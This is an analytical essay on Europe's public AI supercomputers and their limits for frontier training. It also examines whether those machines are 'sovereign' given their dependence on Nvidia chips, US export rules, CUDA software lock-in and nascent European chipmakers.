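The programme is too small for frontier training mainly because its budget is too small, though spreading the money over many sites also reduces the number of GPUs it buys. HammerHAI and Mimer together cost about €85 million and have about 1,260 GPUs. If the extra GPUs at IT4LIA cost about €34,000 each, the same money would have bought almost 2,500 there. But even if the combined budget of the four EuroHPC machines in Nvidia's release, about €504 million, had been spent in one place, it would have bought around 14,000 GPUs, or 49,000 H100-equivalents,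 which is less than a quarter of Colossus.

Most research needs far less computing. Training Grok 4 is estimated to have taken about 900 times as many operations as training a model like EuroLLM-22B. A university studying how training data affects a model's errors learns more from twenty small models than from one large one, because it can change one thing at a time. Much work on medicine, materials or weather also needs far less computing, as the models are often small, and good data is harder to get than computing power.

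Researchers can also study large models without training them. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 560 gigabytes in Nvidia's FP4 format, and each of HammerHAI's four-GPU boards has 744 gigabytes of GPU memory, so one board can run such a model if its developer has published it. Even Mimer, with 100 boards, could let dozens of groups do this at once.

Small, scattered machines are probably most useful for training people. An engineer with 64 GPUs can learn to split a model across them, find out why half of them are idle and recover from a failure. Most of these skills carry over to a cluster of 10,000. Mimer could support six 64-GPU projects at once. A country with its own machine also gets technicians who know how to run one, and Europe will need them if it builds the gigafactories.

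This defence works only if the machines' supporters don't promise more. A small model can be excellent at translating Romansh and still be useless to a company that needs the best available programming assistant. European firms will continue to depend on models from elsewhere for such assistants unless someone in Europe has a very large site and the money to use it for months.

Whether Europe should build such sites depends on what its developers would do with them. Open Future objects that the gigafactory plan is based on an assumed future need for computing "of this kind and scale", and that building the sites will steer European AI towards very large models. The tender lets consortia count global cloud companies as customers, which suggests that EuroHPC isn't sure of European demand either. If most European developers adapt existing models, more machines of IT4LIA's size would meet their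 needs and be ready sooner. If they want to train frontier models of their own, even a full-size gigafactory may be too small by the time it opens.

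## What sovereignty means when the chips are American

EuroHPC, CINECA and Nvidia all call the new supercomputers "sovereign", although American chips will do nearly all of the computing. Sovereignty in computing means that the people who depend on a computer control it. A buyer can have a lot of one kind of control and almost none of another.

### Five kinds of control

Data can be stored in one country and be under the legal control of another, because a government can order a company on its territory to hand over users' files or stop a service, even if the company runs the computers abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, American authorities can require American providers to produce data they control, wherever they store it.

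Operational control belongs to whoever holds the administrator passwords, admits users and decides whose work runs first. Control over the software belongs to whoever can change the programs, repair them or end the licence. Control over supply belongs to whoever can provide or refuse chips, spare parts and, a few years later, the next machine.

The table rates how much control Europeans have over IT4LIA in Bologna and over a typical cloud region (a group of data centres) that an American company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google runs in the EU.

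| Kind of control | IT4LIA | American cloud region in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Data location | High: the data stays in Bologna | High, if the contract keeps the data in the region |
| Law | High for data, partial for the chips, which remain under US export rules | Partial: EU law applies, but the provider must also obey US orders |
| Operation | High: an Italian university consortium runs it | Low: the American company runs it |
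| Software | Partial: CINECA chooses the software, but Nvidia writes the essential GPU programs | Low: the provider chooses the software and can change it |
| Supply | Low: the GPUs come from one American company | Low: the provider uses American chips, sometimes its own |

IT4LIA offers clearly more sovereignty than a cloud contract on law, operation and software. It offers the same on location, if the cloud contract is well drafted, and hardly more on supply.

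### Two arguments about the same machines

Supporters of the programme define control as deciding who uses a computer and under what law. Public bodies own and run these machines in Europe, so each new one gives Europe more control.

EuroHPC JU announced HammerHAI under the heading "AI infrastructure for European digital sovereignty". It argued that the machine could run applications that firms usually take to a commercial cloud, but in Germany and under EU data security rules. EuroHPC JU also quoted Gabriella Scipione, CINECA's HPC director, as saying that IT4LIA would provide a "secure, sovereign and high-performance environment". Her colleague Daniele Cesarini called the project a "strategic cornerstone" of sovereign European infrastructure in an October 2025 press release from the Dutch chip company Axelera AI.

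The argument is strong because, without the public machines, users would probably rely on American cloud providers. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, quotes a European Commission report that lists the EU's five largest cloud providers, all of them American. According to the report, relying on such companies exposes data to "third-country access" and puts continuity of service at risk. A start-up that trains its model on the public machine in Stuttgart avoids both problems for as long as its grant lasts.

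The definition is weak because it covers only what owners can do with a machine they already have. A supercomputer lasts about six years before its owner needs another.

Critics define sovereignty more strictly, saying Europe controls its computing only if no single foreign party can withhold what it needs. Nvidia says it supplies over 90% of the AI factory buildout, and American law governs its exports. By this reasoning, every new machine makes Europe more dependent.

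Harold observes that "for all the talk about sovereign AI", Nvidia is supplying much of the hardware and software. Stan makes the same point about the planned gigafactories, whose chips "will still come from America". Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) describes Europe's supercomputers as "entirely reliant" on GPUs from a few American firms. It also quotes Holger Hoos, a founder of a European confederation of AI laboratories, who says losing access to Nvidia's best chips would seriously harm Europe's competitiveness.

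The new Nvidia machines entering service in 2026 raised the company's share of EuroHPC's GPUs, and the AMD systems on order should lower it again. Dependence on the United States could hardly grow by this measure, because the American share was already close to 100%. But the consequences of a US cut-off become more serious as more hospitals, firms and public offices come to rely on AI.

The strict definition also has a problem, because hardly any country meets it. American chip companies depend on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, so by the critics' standard the United States doesn't control its computing either. Hoos mentions ASML as possible leverage for Europe, though he thinks using it could severely damage the company. It is more useful to ask how likely a supplier is to withhold its products and how much harm that would do.

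### The rule that divided the EU

In January 2025, the United States came close to restricting chip sales to much of the EU. A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. It exempted 18 close allies, including ten EU countries. The other 17 EU members faced import caps that they could raise only by negotiating with Washington, according to Fortune (2025). The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists these 17 countries, including Poland, Portugal, Greece, Luxembourg and the three Baltic states.

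EuroHPC buys supercomputers jointly for countries that the rule exempted and countries that it restricted. Science|Business reported that five of the nine supercomputers EuroHPC had commissioned by then were in restricted countries, as were three more that it planned. The five machines that Nvidia described in June 2026 are all in exempted countries, while MeluXina-AI in Luxembourg and DAEDALUS in Greece are in restricted ones.

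The caps would have affected the largest projects most. Smaller orders, such as those from universities and research organisations, were exempt, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Tougher US AI chip-export rules concern EU*. The exemption covered up to about 1,700 H100 GPUs a year for each buyer, and the cap for a country was about 50,000 through 2027. American rules rate a chip by multiplying its dense speed by the number of bits in the format. A Blackwell GPU scores 40,000 points (5,000 teraflops in FP8, times 8) and an H100 about 16,000. The 1,008 GPUs in MeluXina-AI would therefore count as about 2,500 H100s, which is over the exemption limit but only 5% of Luxembourg's cap.

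A cap of that size would have ruled out a full-size gigafactory unless Washington agreed to an exception. Even the minimum for a large site, about 29,000 Blackwell GPUs, would count as more than 70,000 H100s. Greece and Portugal both support bids for large sites, and either plan would have needed an exception.

European officials objected to the rule at once. Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's technology and trade commissioners, wrote in a joint statement that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Hoos said he couldn't imagine why Germany should be exempt but not Luxembourg. He also warned the exempt countries that a later administration could extend the restrictions to them. Nvidia opposed the rule too, calling it "misguided".

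Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration began to withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The Commerce Department called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement (Jenner & Block, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*).

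The department submitted a draft replacement for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). It did not formally remove most of the old rule until 19 November 2026, so for 18 months European buyers had to rely on a promise not to enforce it.

Washington put 17 EU members in a lower tier without their agreement, but the caps never applied to any European order. American chip companies lose money when they can't sell to Europe, and their objections were influential. Steve Conway, an analyst at the American firm Intersect360 Research, told Science|Business that restrictions also risk pushing the affected countries to develop their own technology. A lasting ban on chips for all of Europe therefore seems unlikely, but limits on particular countries, users or purposes are quite plausible.

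### A restriction after delivery

A government can block an order much more easily than it can disable a finished machine. If the United States banned chip exports to Italy two years after IT4LIA opened, the computer would keep working, but CINECA would have trouble getting replacement GPUs. If 5% of them failed each year, IT4LIA would have about 6,700 of its 8,200 left after four years without replacements.

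If an export ban came after delivery, aging hardware would probably do more harm than broken parts. Hoos expects an AI factory built today to be outdated within three years and to need upgrades, which a ban would stop. The supporters' claim about ownership would therefore hold for a while but gradually matter less.

The United States also regulates how some chips are used after they leave the country. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the rule is meant to stop such companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip exports.

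According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence above 12 million points on the American scale, or about 300 Blackwell GPUs. It also applies when an operator changes how it uses chips it already has, even if the operator took no part in exporting them. Data centres already above the threshold got 90 days to obtain a licence.

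This could affect HammerHAI, a public European machine that specialises in manufacturing. The robot maker KUKA, which is based in Augsburg but owned by the Chinese company Midea, would be a natural customer. If KUKA and other Chinese-owned firms together used more than 300 of the machine's 860 GPUs, the Stuttgart centre would apparently need permission from Washington. A typical Fast Lane grant is only about 23 GPUs, so 13 would have to run at the same time to reach the threshold. The case is unlikely, but it is an exception to the claim that Europeans alone decide who uses their machines.

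Congress may go further. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three export control measures aimed at China into the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). One of them, the Chip Security Act, would also apply in Europe. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version covering advanced chips exported to any foreign country. Within a year of enactment, such chips would need a mechanism for checking whether someone had diverted them illegally. Negotiators were expected to release the defence bill's final text in December.

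The mechanism could be an inspection, a company statement or a signal the GPU sends when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Proving where the chips are would be a minor burden for a centre with a public address, such as one in Bologna or Stuttgart. A location signal would not let anyone switch off the machine.

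Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. If Congress passed the bill and it covered chips sold to Europe, the United States could stop a European public computer from working by refusing or cancelling a licence. Owning and operating the computer in Europe would then give far less control than supporters claim.

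Nvidia opposes building off switches into its chips. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor," it said in a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The company has commercial reasons to fight Foster's proposal, which would give foreign buyers a strong incentive to choose other suppliers. But it would have to comply if Congress passed such a law.

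### Updates, prices and requests for data

If Nvidia stopped providing software updates, IT4LIA would keep running on the versions it already had. Its operating system and job queue don't depend on Nvidia, and CINECA could still get fixes for them. But CINECA could not repair most of Nvidia's libraries, because Nvidia doesn't publish their source code. Over time, fewer new AI programs would run on the old versions, and security flaws would go unfixed. A centre that handled medical records might have to disconnect the machine from outside networks within months. Europeans would still control how the machine is run, but it would lose much of its usefulness.

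A customer of an American cloud service would have less time, because the provider runs the service itself and could carry out an order from Washington to stop serving a customer the same day.

A price rise would hurt when the machine needs replacing. EuroHPC seems to fix its budgets in advance, so it would probably get fewer GPUs instead of paying more. If prices rose 20%, the €290 million for IT4LIA would buy about 1,300 fewer GPUs. A European company with 90% of the market could charge high prices too, so the risk has little to do with Nvidia being American. The remedy is competition, and EuroHPC has already ordered AMD systems for Finland and France.

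The public machines offer their strongest protection against American demands for users' data. CINECA is an Italian consortium, so American investigators would normally have to go through the Italian authorities. But a US judge could directly order Amazon or Microsoft to hand over files stored in Frankfurt or Milan. The provider could challenge the order, but the customer would have little influence over the result.

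The protection is weaker if an American supplier can get into the machine. HPE's software will manage users' work on HammerHAI, and another American company, VAST Data, supplies the storage there and in Bologna. If their engineers can connect remotely for maintenance, they may be able to reach users' files. Centres can limit this by allowing such connections only under supervision and by keeping the encryption keys themselves. The critics' argument barely covers this risk, which comes from suppliers having access to files rather than from anyone withholding something.

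### CUDA and the cost of leaving Nvidia

Nvidia's hold on its customers comes partly from CUDA, its platform for programming GPUs. CUDA consists of an extension to ordinary programming languages, a compiler that turns programs into instructions for Nvidia chips, and libraries of tuned routines for tasks such as multiplying matrices. Nvidia launched it in 2007, and developers have since built a great deal of software on it. "As long as researchers work with CUDA, they'll use Nvidia," Philippe Notton told Science|Business. Notton founded SiPearl, a French processor designer, and would benefit if researchers moved away from CUDA.

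How hard it is to leave Nvidia depends on how someone programs. Most AI researchers write in a framework such as PyTorch, which uses Nvidia's libraries on an Nvidia GPU and AMD's, known as ROCm, on an AMD one. The same program often runs on both with few changes. Engineers who have written CUDA code directly have to translate it. AMD's programming language, HIP, copies CUDA closely, and a conversion tool can make many of the changes automatically, such as replacing cudaMalloc with hipMalloc.

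Getting the translated program to run fast takes longer. Nvidia GPUs run a program's parallel strands in groups of 32, while the AMD GPUs in the Finnish supercomputer LUMI use groups of 64. A routine written for groups of 32 may waste half of an AMD chip or even give wrong answers. Number formats can differ too. The shared industry format that AMD supports uses blocks of 32 numbers instead of NVFP4's 16. Developers who have rounded a model to NVFP4 would have to round it again and check that it still works well.

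Work on LUMI has shown that large language models can be trained without CUDA. The American non-profit Ai2 trained its 7-billion-parameter OLMo model twice, once on LUMI and once on Nvidia GPUs, to check that its code worked on both. In 2024 it reported that the two versions scored almost the same. OpenEuroLLM's large computing grant covers LUMI and three machines with Nvidia chips, so its engineers must be able to use both kinds of chip.

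These are experienced teams that mostly use standard frameworks. A start-up with two engineers and a product built on Nvidia's specialised libraries might need months to move, and small companies are the main intended users of the AI factories. Free computing time on Nvidia machines could strengthen the lock-in, because these companies will build their first products with CUDA and later look for a commercial provider that supports it. EuroHPC could reduce this risk by paying engineers to help users write programs that run on both kinds of chip. Notton similarly proposed that European research money go first to applications that use alternative software.

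The lock-in may also spread to quantum computing. Harold points out that Nvidia does not need to guess which type of quantum computer will succeed, because every type needs conventional chips to control it. If European quantum companies build their systems around CUDA-Q, they will depend on Nvidia even if they design every part of the quantum processor themselves.

Moving to AMD solves only part of the problem. With two suppliers, EuroHPC can resist a price rise and cope if one company stops providing updates. But AMD is also American, so a US export ban could stop deliveries from both companies at once. CINECA would still have little control over supply if it had chosen AMD.

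### How much of the machines is European

IT4LIA and HammerHAI use European chips only in their inference partitions. Both partitions have Axelera accelerators, and IT4LIA's also has SiPearl CPUs. EuroHPC doesn't give the number of chips, speed or budget for either partition.

The European chips probably provide very little of the computing capacity in either machine, because the Nvidia GPUs account for all of the advertised inference speed. The European chips could be useful for certain jobs, but users could not move their work onto them if the Nvidia GPUs became unavailable. The European chips are also only for inference, so neither machine could use them to train a large model.

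Axelera's chips are at an early stage as data-centre products. In October 2025 the company promised in a press release to ship Europa, a more powerful chip, in the first half of 2026, and Cesarini said CINECA was ready to "host and validate" it. In a presentation for an event in May, Axelera AI (2026) summed up its product line as "M.2 today, Europa tomorrow". M.2 is a small card format common in laptops. The presentation promotes inference on under 3 watts for equipment such as drones and binoculars, while a single Blackwell GPU can use 1,200 watts.

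The partitions make most sense as a test. A young chip company needs a demanding first customer to find faults in its hardware and software, and a public computing centre can be that customer without risking its main service. CINECA's word "validate" describes this purpose better than EuroHPC's claim that the partition will strengthen Europe's AI capabilities.

EuroHPC is also funding future European chips through DARE, a project based on RISC-V, a set of basic processor instructions that anyone may use without a licence. EuroHPC and participating states are giving Axelera up to €61.6 million through DARE to develop Titania, an inference chip for supercomputers, according to the University of Bristol's *Axelera AI Secures up to €61.6 Million Grant*. Axelera plans to bring Titania to market in 2028, IO+ reports.

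The grant equals about a fifth of IT4LIA's budget, or less than two hours of revenue for Nvidia's data-centre business. A small company can design a good chip for one purpose without matching Nvidia's spending, but it also has to provide compilers, libraries and support for years. Notton told Science|Business that a European GPU would take far more investment than Europe has made so far.

A European design would not remove every foreign dependency. TSMC makes SiPearl's first processor, Rhea1, in Taiwan, using processor cores designed by the British company Arm. A European chip as powerful as Nvidia's could also fall under the same American export controls, because chip designers almost everywhere use American design software, and the foreign direct product rule lets the United States control some advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the November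 rule keeps the worldwide reach of that rule. A European design would still be worth having, because it would give Europe its own engineers and a company that Washington could not direct as easily.

### Buy-European rules and letters of intent

The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs, wants the EU to favour European companies in its gigafactory programme. In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), it asks EuroHPC to reject any consortium that a large non-European cloud company controls, and to reserve computing time for European users. It cites an article of the EuroHPC regulation that allows restrictions on foreign participants when their involvement would harm the EU's autonomy or security.

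These proposals would give Europe more control over how computing sites are run and which laws apply to them, but not over the supply of chips. A site run by a European company would be much less exposed to American demands for data than one run by Amazon. But the letter is about cloud companies and doesn't ask for European chips, so a consortium could meet all its conditions with a site full of Nvidia GPUs.

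The tender allows consortia to buy hardware from Europe or "likeminded countries", according to the European Commission's description, reproduced by CDE Almería. It also lets them reserve part of their purchases for European start-ups, but doesn't require it. Even a small quota could matter to a young company. If a large site spent €1.2 billion on computing equipment, a 5% quota would be worth €60 million, about as much as the whole Titania grant. The gigafactories' backers also hope that large, predictable demand will encourage companies to design AI processors in Europe and eventually make them there, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*.

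If Axelera meets its 2028 target, Titania will be available before the gigafactories expand to full size, and many of the ready-made services they must offer rely on inference. With a fixed quota, however, taxpayers would pay for equipment that customers avoided if the European chips turned out to be slow or unreliable. EuroHPC could limit that risk by buying only chips that pass tests in Bologna and Stuttgart.

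The Commission has turned to American companies for the main supply of chips. It has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that consortia have "seamless access to necessary hardware", according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. The letters follow from the EU's trade deal with the United States. The Commission's description includes no quantities, prices or penalties, and a letter of intent usually doesn't bind either side to a sale.

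The letters could still help in a shortage, when Nvidia has to choose which customers to supply first. Having three suppliers also helps if one raises its prices. But the letters can't protect Europe from an American export restriction, because all three companies would have to obey it.

Closer ties between governments may offer more protection. The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece have joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on secure supply chains for chips and AI, according to SEMI Europe's *June EU Policy Brief* (2026). Washington has less reason to restrict sales to its partners, and ASML gives the Netherlands something to bargain with. But the January 2025 rule imposed caps on Poland and the Baltic states even though they were already close military allies of the United States.

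### Whether Europe should wait for its own chips

An obvious objection to the critics' argument is that, taken to its conclusion, it might require Europe to stop buying American machines until it can build its own, and that waiting would do more harm than dependence does. Virkkunen has come close to making this objection, telling reporters that access to large-scale computing is "a strategic necessity for Europe as AI development accelerates".

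The reply is reasonable because neither Axelera nor SiPearl has announced a chip for training large models, so no one knows how long the wait would last. Researchers and companies would still need computers, and many would rent them from American cloud providers. That would leave them with the same American chips and less control over law, operation and software.

Renting would probably be more expensive too. IT4LIA costs roughly €62 million a year, including electricity. Renting the same amount of computing at an assumed €2 per GPU-hour would cost €140 million.

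The reply does less to justify buying almost everything from Nvidia. Europe can install American machines now and still spend more on alternatives, and some precautions are cheap. A stock of 400 spare GPUs, about 5% of those in IT4LIA, would cost roughly €14 million and cover about a year of failures at the rate assumed above. Contracts can give operators the right to keep using the last software version if a supplier stops updates, and can forbid unsupervised remote access. Ordering some systems from AMD protects against high prices and keeps European engineers familiar with a second platform.

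None of these measures would supply new machines if the United States refused to sell them. Europe would need another source of chips, and developing one will take years of public orders for products that are at first worse than Nvidia's.
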